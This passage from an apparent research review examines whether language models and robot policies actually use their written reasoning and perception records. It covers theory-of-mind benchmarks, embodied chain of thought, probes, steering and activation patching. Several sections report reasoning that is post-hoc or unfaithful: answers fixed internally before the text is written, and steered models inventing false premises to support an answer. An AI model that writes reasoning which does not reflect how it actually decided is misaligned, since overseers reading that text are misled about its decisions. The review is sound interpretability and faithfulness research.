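| Model | Behaviour: no reminder | Behaviour: reminder | Judgement: no reminder | Judgement: reminder |
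|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 12.2% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 59.8% | 54.6% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 82.8% | 15.3% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2% | 89.5% | 10.0% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.4% | 93.5% | 9.6% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 96.9% | 24.9% | 84.1% |

For the stronger models, the reminder raised behaviour accuracy by about 30 points, which is some of the best evidence that a stated perception can influence a later prediction. But as Gu and colleagues point out, the reminder also signals that awareness matters, and that hint alone might account for much of the gain. A false reminder would separate the two effects. If the prompt stated that Mary was aware of the mould, a model that used the statement should switch to predicting that she would report it.

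GPT-3.5's results come closest to such a test. It answered 63.5% of the awareness questions wrongly, so most of its reminders were false, and its behaviour accuracy rose by less than 5 points. We would expect a small gain if the content of the reminders mattered, but GPT-3.5 was also the weakest model overall and might have gained little even from true reminders.

The reminder often failed to produce correct judgements. Llama 3.1 405B wrote correct reminders for 97.8% of the stories but judged only 25.8% of the actions correctly. So in at least 72% of the stories, it called the action unreasonable even though its input included its own statement that the character was unaware. The smaller Llama model did worse with the reminder than without it.

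Gu and colleagues also tried two instructions, one to think step by step and one to consider what each person is aware of. The table gives judgement accuracy with each instruction alone and with both.

| Model | Neither | Consider awareness | Step by step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 20.5% | 39.2% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.9% | 52.2% | 39.4% | 77.8% |

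GPT-4o gained 5 points from the hint about awareness, 24 from reasoning step by step, and 71 from both together. Neither the hint nor the extra text alone explains the 71-point gain, so it seems to matter that the model writes about awareness. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the hint was in the system prompt in one condition and next to the step-by-step instruction in the other. Also, since every character is unaware, a model that reacted to the hint by always treating people as unaware would improve just as much.

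A model can also mention awareness and then disregard it. In one response, Claude concluded that an action was unreasonable "regardless of the awareness of the specific issue". It may have been using a different standard of reasonableness, by which a bad purchase is unreasonable whatever the buyer knew. The behaviour question is a cleaner test because what Mary knows directly affects whether she pays.

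### Predicting a move and playing against it

SimpleToM compares two answers about someone else. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) instead compare a model's prediction about another player with the model's own next move. They call the ability to predict others' behaviour *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to it *functional* theory of mind.

Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that plays the same move every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. *Regret* is how many fewer points per round a player averages than the best possible play would. Against an opponent that always plays rock, paper averages 1 and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1.

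| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had played to beat its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |

The middle column follows almost exactly from the first. A player that acts on a correct prediction wins. A wrong prediction leads to a tie, which is 1 point worse than a win, or a loss, which is 2 points worse, for an average regret of 1.5. Mixtral's predictions were wrong 3.3% of the time, so acting on them would give a regret of about 0.033 × 1.5, or 0.05. Its actual regret was more than ten times as high. Llama 2 predicted the opponent's move correctly 92% of the time but played only a little better than a random player.

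*Agentic Large Language Models* describes this as a gap between knowing and doing, and Nickel and colleagues take it as support for the view that models rely partly on memorization or shortcuts. The order of the steps in this experiment is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The model made its prediction after choosing its move, so the prediction could not have influenced the move.

Riemer and colleagues also asked for the prediction first and included it in the prompt for the move. With a question-and-answer prompt, Mixtral's regret was 0.881 without a prediction and 0.643 with one. The predictions were right 92% of the time, and playing to beat them would have given a regret of 0.119. Including the prediction may have helped, but Mixtral's moves often did not follow from it.

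They then told Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move, much as Jung and colleagues supplied gold records. Its regret fell from 0.444 to 0.238, and to 0.153 when the prompt also stressed choosing the best response. But in a version without the history of earlier rounds, regret rose to 1.275, which is worse than random play.

At that point the model only had to work out what beats a move it had been told about. Its failure suggests that its better results came largely from the history, for instance from repeating moves that had won before. If so, its replies beat the true move in most rounds even though they came mainly from another part of the prompt. Riemer and colleagues blame the difficulty of reasoning over long inputs. That fits their results on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where removing either the history or the table of payoffs helped a great deal, but it doesn't explain why a shorter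 prompt made Rock, Paper, Scissors so much harder.

Choosing each move equally often is the game's equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, and this could be a defence of the models. Riemer and colleagues reply that the strategy guards against the worst possible opponent and ignores the actual one. Against an opponent who plays rock for dozens of rounds, it wins far fewer rounds than playing paper would.

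A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output reversed the pattern. Its regret against the single-move opponent was 0.074, slightly better than the simple learning program's, but only 63.7% of the predictions it gave when asked were right. If it had acted on those predictions, its regret would have been 0.544, so it must have based its moves on something else. It did much worse against an opponent that varied its play in a tit-for-tat style, with a regret of 0.906.

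### Robots that describe what they see

Some robot systems write down what they observe immediately before acting. A *vision-language-action model* takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the mushroom in the pot", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained one to write text before each movement. The text restates the task, gives a plan, names the current subtask and the direction to move, and then lists the positions of the gripper and each object in the image. The object list is the part most like a perception record, but it covers what the robot itself perceives.

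The policy (the model that chooses actions) succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for the same base model without the text. A version that wrote only about subtasks succeeded in 48%, so the details about movement and position seem to account for most of the gain.

Zawalski and colleagues report that the text often matches what the robot does, but they caution that the policy could write one plan and follow another. A match is also weak evidence that the robot's actions depend on the text. Suppose the target is on the left in half the trials and on the right in the other half, and a policy gets both the written direction and the movement from the image. If each is correct 95% of the time, with independent errors, the text and the movement will agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of trials, even though the text has no effect on the movement.

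The training data makes this kind of agreement likely. To label each training example with a direction, Zawalski and colleagues calculated which way the arm had actually moved over the next four time steps. The policy therefore learned to write "move left" in the same situations in which it learned to move left. *Do What You Say* (2025) gives a general form of the training objective for such policies,

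loss = λ_reason × (error in the text) + λ_act × (error in the actions),

where the λs are weights. Nothing in it directly penalizes an action that contradicts the text. A policy can reduce both errors by looking carefully at the image each time.

That paper calls the mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome a faithfulness gap. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) instead defines faithfulness by what produced the action, and treats it as separate from whether the text improves performance. Unlike answers to belief questions, physical outcomes can differ from the plan even when the plan guided the movement. If the policy writes "grasp the corn" and the corn slips out of the gripper, for example, the plan may still have guided the attempt.

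### Checking the written objects against the image

In one failed trial, the robot was told to pick up the screwdriver. The policy labelled a hammer as the screwdriver, and the robot reached for the hammer. The labelling mistake is easy to see in the image, but it doesn't show that the label caused the reach. The policy may have confused the two tools when it processed the image, in which case it would have reached for the hammer even without the label.

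*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which a policy of this type described features that were wrong or absent from the image and still completed the task. The success can't have depended on those statements. The errors may have concerned unimportant objects, just as a perception record may wrongly leave out an unimportant event such as Jackson's arrival. The paper doesn't report a rate, so we can't tell how often this happens.

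The most useful cases would be those where the policy writes the wrong position for the object it has to pick up. If the gripper goes to the written position, the policy probably used the text, or else made the same visual error twice. If the gripper goes to the object, the position must have come from the image. People would need to mark the true positions, because the training labels came from an object detector that makes mistakes, and a policy could reproduce those labels perfectly while describing the scene wrongly.

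### Correcting the text and leaving it out

Zawalski and colleagues also changed the policy's written reasoning. They chose tasks on which the policy had succeeded only 32% of the time and let a person interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to fit the remark, and the policy used the corrected text for the next five steps. The researchers report that success increased by 48%, apparently meaning percentage points, which would bring it to about 80%. Two policies that do not write reasoning improved less when given the same kind of feedback in their instructions.

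This is much better evidence of dependence than agreement is, because the correction reached the policy only through the text. But it doesn't show which part of the text mattered. Some remarks described the scene, while others, such as "release the mushroom now!", were instructions, so the policy might follow written commands and ignore written observations. Zawalski and colleagues also tested only helpful corrections, not false ones.

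Chen and colleagues asked whether such policies still need to write out their reasoning after learning to do so. In *reasoning dropout*, they trained a policy on examples with and without written reasoning, then ran it without the reasoning. In *reasoning pre-training*, they first trained a policy to write the reasoning, then trained it only to act. The table compares success rates on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and on a real robot arm with tasks based on the Bridge dataset.

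| Training | Text at run time | LIBERO-90 | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | None | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Embodied chain of thought | Full reasoning | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout | None | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning pre-training | None | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Actions with filler tokens | Filler only | 63.4–63.9% | – |

On LIBERO-90, the dropout policy kept almost all of the gain without writing any reasoning. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning for these tasks varies so little that the policy can learn it during training. Filler tokens lowered success, so the gain didn't come from longer output either.

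The Bridge tasks were more varied, and leaving out the text reduced performance more. Embodied chain of thought scored 27 points higher than training on actions alone. Pre-training kept about 19 of those points and dropout about 10. The standard errors are 4 to 5 points, so dropout's shortfall is fairly clear, but pre-training's could be chance. The text seemed to help most when the robot had to reach for an unfamiliar object, such as ketchup, a wrench or a mallet. On those tasks, the policy that wrote its reasoning succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 22.2% for dropout and 0% for pre-training, though these percentages could come from as few as nine attempts each.

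These results undermine the usual inference that if a policy performs better when it writes text, it depends on that text. Learning to write about objects can change how a policy processes images, and the improvement can remain after it stops writing. Researchers who compare a policy trained to reason with one that wasn't would credit the text with a gain that came from the training. The inference fails for other reasons in prompted language models, since a prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

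But Chen and colleagues trained the dropout and pre-training policies to act without any text, so their success shows only that text isn't necessary. A policy that does write text might still use it to choose its actions.

### Conflicting results from one robot policy

Two papers from 2026 altered the reasoning of the same policy, DeepThinkVLA, and reached opposite conclusions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, the researchers replaced an object in the robot's instruction with another, which made the robot fail more often. In a preregistered test, they then kept the false instruction but replaced the policy's reasoning with what it had written for the original instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate on a set of tasks called LIBERO-Goal. They conclude that changing the reasoning text can repair or corrupt the robot's behaviour.

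*When Reasoning Helps Action* (October 2026) reports edits to single claims in a robot policy's reasoning. The researchers changed "is now holding" to "is now not holding", for example, or altered an object's identity, a spatial relation or the choice of action. They ran the same 100 episodes in each condition. The edits did not move the robot's actions in the intended direction, even though the policy's developers had used reinforcement learning to strengthen the link between its reasoning and its actions. When the researchers changed action words, such as "grasp" to "release", the gripper command changed in only 18.8% of the edited segments. We would expect a change in most of them if the text controlled the gripper.

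The two results may be compatible. In LIBERO-Goal, language alone determines the goal, and the instruction was false, so the policy could learn what to do only from the replaced reasoning. The camera image shows whether the gripper is holding something, so the policy can act correctly without the written claim. The first experiment also replaced the whole text, while the second changed only one phrase, and the rest might still have implied the original action.

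If that explanation is right, the policy uses its text for information it can't get elsewhere and otherwise acts on the image. A language model with the radish story in its input is like the robot with a clear view of its gripper, so changing the model's record is more likely to have an effect when the story doesn't make clear where Liam is.

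## What internal activity shows about who saw what

The robot policy seems to have acted on the camera image regardless of its text about the gripper. Similarly, a language model may have inferred from the radish story that Liam missed the move before it writes its perception record. If so, the record may only repeat information the model would have used anyway. Researchers can look for signs of this earlier inference in the model's internal activity.

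A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words). It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which each layer updates in turn. By the end of the radish story, before the model has written anything, its activations may contain the information that Liam missed the move.

### Reading beliefs from activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations. For the radish story, an experimenter would run the model on many stories in which the character saw the move and many in which the character missed it. The experimenter would then store the activations at the last token of each story and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe does better than chance on new stories, the activations contain information correlated with whether the character saw the move.

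A probe can test whether this information is present, but not whether the model uses it, a distinction that *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also makes. The probe may also detect something simpler than the experimenter intended. If Liam leaves in every story where he misses the move and stays in all the others, a probe could score perfectly by detecting the word "leaves". Adding stories in which he leaves after the move would show whether the probe relies on that word.

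Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on Mistral 7B using BigToM stories, including the one about Noor's milk pitcher. They followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained separate probes on each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. A probe computed

p = σ(w · x + b),

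where x is the head's activation at the last token, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result to a probability. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether Noor would believe it.

Many heads allowed accurate predictions about reality. For Noor's belief, most heads did no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy. Whether Noor believes the statement depends on which milk it names and on whether she noticed the swap. A probe of this kind, given only those two facts separately, could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. A score above 80% therefore suggests that the model had already combined them. The margin is small, though, and these were the best of many heads.

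Zhu and colleagues tested whether the representations affected answers by pushing the activations of selected heads along directions the probes had found, a method called *steering*. The table shows accuracy on questions about what the character believes. "Both" is the share of scenarios in which the model answered both the true-belief and the false-belief versions correctly.

| Model and direction | True belief | False belief | Both |
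|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "The character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| "The character believes this, and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| "The character believes this, and it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The third row illustrates the difference between a model containing information and using it. Probes could read the character's belief from some heads, but steering along the direction the probes found changed almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality may have overpowered the belief signal.

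The last direction in each group had large effects, but not all of them were improvements in reasoning. This direction pushes the model towards treating the character as mistaken, whatever the story says. DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy rose by 27 points, its true-belief accuracy fell by 10, and it answered both versions correctly about as often as before. Mistral's rise from 31% to 58% is harder to attribute to a general bias, because the model had to give different answers to the two versions. Its activations probably already distinguished them, and the push may have offset a tendency to report what is true rather than what the character believes.

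Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) report similar results in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* for models that take images as well as text. Attention heads distinguished what different characters could know, and adjusting those heads improved performance. But such representations may be fragile. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models' representations of other people's beliefs shift when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter, while their representations of reality are fairly stable.

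### Copying activations from one run to another

*Activation patching* tests more directly whether the model uses information about who saw what. The experimenter runs the model on two stories, one in which Liam left before the move and one in which he stayed. In a third run, on the story where he left, they replace the activations at one layer and one token with those from the story where he stayed. If the answer changes from "crate" to "bottle", the copied activations contained something that the answer depends on. This applies the logic of mediation analysis on text to activations instead of written reasoning.

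Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching to work out how models keep track of two characters' beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question might be what Carla believes the cup contains. The prompt instructs the model to answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container.

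They studied Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B, which all answered more than 80% of these questions correctly. Many smaller models did not. Each patching experiment used 80 pairs of stories. The layer numbers below are for Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers.

The model numbers the characters, the containers and the drinks separately, each in order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each number 1, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each number 2. The model then stores the character's and the container's numbers at the position of the drink, which links the three.

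When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their numbers to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads there find the earlier position with matching numbers and retrieve the number of the drink, in this case 2. Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*. A second lookback uses the drink's number to retrieve the word "coffee".

| Layers | Position | What the patches indicate |
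|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their order numbers |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | The numbers of the matching character, container and drink |
| 34–52 | Last token of the prompt | The number of the right drink |
| From 56 | Last token of the prompt | The drink itself |

The best evidence for the numbers comes from a patch that produced an answer neither story would give. In the original story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. The other story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so its right answer was "tea", the first drink. When Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activations from the other story into the original after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied them at any layer between 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", the first drink in the original story.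 At those layers, the activations must have carried something like "the first drink" rather than the word "tea".

The "beer" result doesn't fit the explanation that the patch merely disrupted the model. A patch can put a model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, and that disruption alone may change the answer. But disruption might produce many kinds of errors, so it would be a strange coincidence if it repeatedly produced the predicted wrong drink.

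### When one character can observe another

In another set of stories, Prakash and colleagues added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob now has a belief about Carla's cup, so the right answer to a question about that belief changes from "unknown" to "coffee".

Researchers ran the model on a story in which Bob could not observe Carla and patched in activations from one in which he could. Patching the sentences about who can observe whom changed the answer between layers 10 and 23. Patching the question and the tokens after it changed the answer from layer 31 onwards. Between those ranges, neither patch changed the answer alone, but patching both places did so at every layer from 10 up.

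Prakash and colleagues explain this with a third lookback. The model creates a marker for the visibility sentence and keeps one copy there and another at the question. Between layers 24 and 31, it matches the two copies and retrieves information about the character Bob can observe. Patching only one place leaves the copies mismatched, so the retrieval fails. A patch can therefore have no effect even when the information is in the model, as it was at layer 27. They have not established exactly what the lookback retrieves, but further tests suggest it is Carla's order number.

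The sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" closely resembles a line in a perception record. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a written statement about who can see whom influences a model's answer, through activations that researchers can locate. But the statement was already in the prompt, so the model didn't have to write it, and the model answered immediately.

The radish story also requires more of the model than these stories do. It never states who can observe whom, so the model has to infer from Liam's departure that he missed the move. Liam also has a belief that used to be true. In these stories, the contents of Bob's bottle don't change, and a character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it.

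A check on BigToM addresses the second difference. Llama 3 70B showed a similar pattern of layers on these stories, and patches switched the belief it attributed to a character between true and false. Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they could not run all their experiments on BigToM. The model also encoded the information along different directions in its activations than it did for the Bob and Carla stories, so a probe trained on one set of stories might fail on the other.

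When a third character was added, all three models could still answer if nobody could observe anyone else, and Qwen used the same two lookbacks. But none of them answered reliably when the story included statements about who could observe whom. The radish story also has three characters, Liam, Jackson and Owen, so it is uncertain whether the visibility mechanism would carry over to it.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that models reuse their mechanism for first-order beliefs when one belief is nested in another. SymbolicToM, in contrast, builds a separate graph for each nesting.

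### Answers that are readable before the reasoning ends

Prakash and colleagues' models wrote no reasoning. For models that do, several studies ask how early a probe can predict the final answer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters at the last token before the reasoning began. They measured the probe's success by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random case where the model will answer "yes" above a random case where the model will answer "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

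| Task | Average accuracy gain from reasoning | Probe AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.993–0.998 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | +1.2 | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is this statement about sports plausible? | +9.4 | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | +9.7 | 0.688–0.878 |

Answers were easiest to predict from internal activity before the reasoning began on tasks where reasoning barely helped. Cox and colleagues infer that models compute more of the answer during the reasoning on the logic task. This pattern doesn't hold for every model. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on the logic task (24 points), but its answers to those questions were the easiest to predict beforehand.

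Even when a probe can predict a model's answer before the model writes its reasoning, the answer may still depend on that reasoning. On the anachronism task, the probes were almost perfect, yet replacing the reasoning with a misleading version changed more than half the answers in every model. If the same is true of belief questions, a model's internal activity could encode that Liam missed the move before the model writes anything, and a false written record of what he saw could still lead it to the wrong answer.

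Cox and colleagues also steered the models towards the opposite answer, which often worked. The models then sometimes supported the new answer with a false premise, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and sometimes stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A perception record can fail in the same two ways when a cue sways the answer.

But the steering was applied at every token after the prompt, including those just before the answer, so the changed answers don't show that the model's state before the reasoning determined the outcome. Steering in random directions also changed up to about half of the answers, as guessing between two options would. Strong steering often made the output unusable. The worry about unnatural states is much more serious here than for the "beer" patch.

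In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point they compared a probe's output, the model's answer when forced to stop there, and a second language model's judgment of whether the reasoning so far had indicated an answer.

On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the second model could find an answer in the text. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe began with at least 90% confidence in one option and never dropped below that. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe was much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

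Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the second model's accuracy improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text lagged somewhat behind its activations. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

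In smaller models, probes worked well only later in the reasoning. On MMLU, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. On tasks that require step-by-step work, such as counting digits, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that the exact answer became readable only one step before the reasoning ended. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied when models decide to act or abstain. A probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for three quarters of the reasoning, hardly better than the 0.631 from the text alone, but reached 0.976 by the end.

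*Why2Speak* points out that activations after the reasoning may contain information copied from the reasoning itself. A high probe score at that point is therefore weak evidence about what the model had worked out beforehand. For a perception record, the experimenter has to probe before the model writes the first row.

Another problem is that a probe in the middle of the text may predict what the model is about to write better than it predicts the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) looked at the token just before a model's reasoning first named a wrong candidate on a synthetic puzzle. For Qwen3.5 4B, one probe predicted the name about to appear 96.6% of the time. Another probe, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right only 22.1% of the time, little better than chance. The problem is not universal, since the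 final answer was easier to predict than the upcoming candidate on MMLU questions with a different model and a different type of probe.

A perception record for the radish story mentions the crate in row 4 and the bottle in row 6. A probe for "crate" just before row 4 might detect only the word the model is about to write. In an exploratory patching experiment on a puzzle, Han and colleagues also replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those before another's. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a patch.

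### Comparing the internal state, the record and the answer

A limited search in October 2026 found no study that compares a model's internal information about who saw what with a perception record the model wrote. The studies of beliefs include no written perception record, and the studies of written reasoning use exam questions, puzzles and similar tasks.

An experimenter could combine them by taking three readings from each story. The first comes from a probe at the last token before the record, which indicates whether the model internally represents Liam as having seen the move or missed it. The second is the record itself, which in Jung and colleagues' format either includes Liam's name beside the sentence about the bottle or doesn't. The third is the model's answer. Each reading has two possible values, so there are eight combinations for the story in which Liam left.

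| Internal state | Record | Answer | What it might mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Missed | Crate | The record restates what the model had worked out. The answer may come from either. |
| Missed | Missed | Bottle | The model failed to use correct information, or something else swayed the answer. |
| Missed | Saw | Crate | The record contradicts the internal state, and the answer follows the internal state. |
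| Missed | Saw | Bottle | The false record misled the model, or the model wrote it to fit an answer it already favoured. |
| Saw | Missed | Crate | Writing the record corrected an early mistake, and the answer follows the record. |
| Saw | Missed | Bottle | The record is right, but the answer follows the early mistake. |
| Saw | Saw | Bottle | The model made one mistake and stuck to it. |
| Saw | Saw | Crate | Another influence produced the right answer, or two mistakes cancelled out. |

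The seventh row could be an example of faithful reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that reasoning can reflect what a model relied on and still be wrong.

Stories in the fifth row would be the best sign that writing a record helps, but probe errors would also put stories there. If a model always gets the internal state, the record and the answer right, but the probe is right only 90% of the time, one story in ten will appear in the fifth row by mistake. To check, the experimenter could ask the model about the same stories without having it write a record first. If the model really represented Liam as seeing the move, it should usually answer "bottle".

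Most responses from a strong model would probably fall in the first row, and patching can help show where those answers come from. The experimenter copies activations from the story in which Liam stayed into the story in which he left. With these activations copied in, the model answers once without a record and once after the fixed sentence "Liam did not see Owen move the radish to the bottle".

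If the patch changes the answer to "bottle" both with and without the record, the model is answering from its internal state, and the record at most restates that state. If the patch works only without the record, the record has supplied the information again and the answer relies on that second copy. If the patch works in neither case, it probably missed the relevant activations, and the test is uninformative. Using the false record from the crossed design without a patch would show what happens when the record contradicts a correct internal state.

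The record's activations can change even when its words stay fixed, because the model computes them partly from the patched story. They may therefore contain information that the words don't. If the answer changed, that would show that it doesn't depend only on the record's words, but the information could still have reached the answer through the record's activations.

These patches need a control, because copying in activations could change the answer by putting the model in an unnatural state. One control is to copy activations from a different story in which Liam also left, which should leave the answer at "crate". Han and colleagues included a control of this kind. When they copied in the activations from another mention of the same candidate, the model still wrote that candidate's name 98% of the time.

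With SimToM or PercepToM, the experimenter would need to probe the second call separately, because the first call's activations don't carry over. All these tests require access to activations, so outside researchers can run them on open models such as Llama and Qwen but not on closed ones such as GPT-5.
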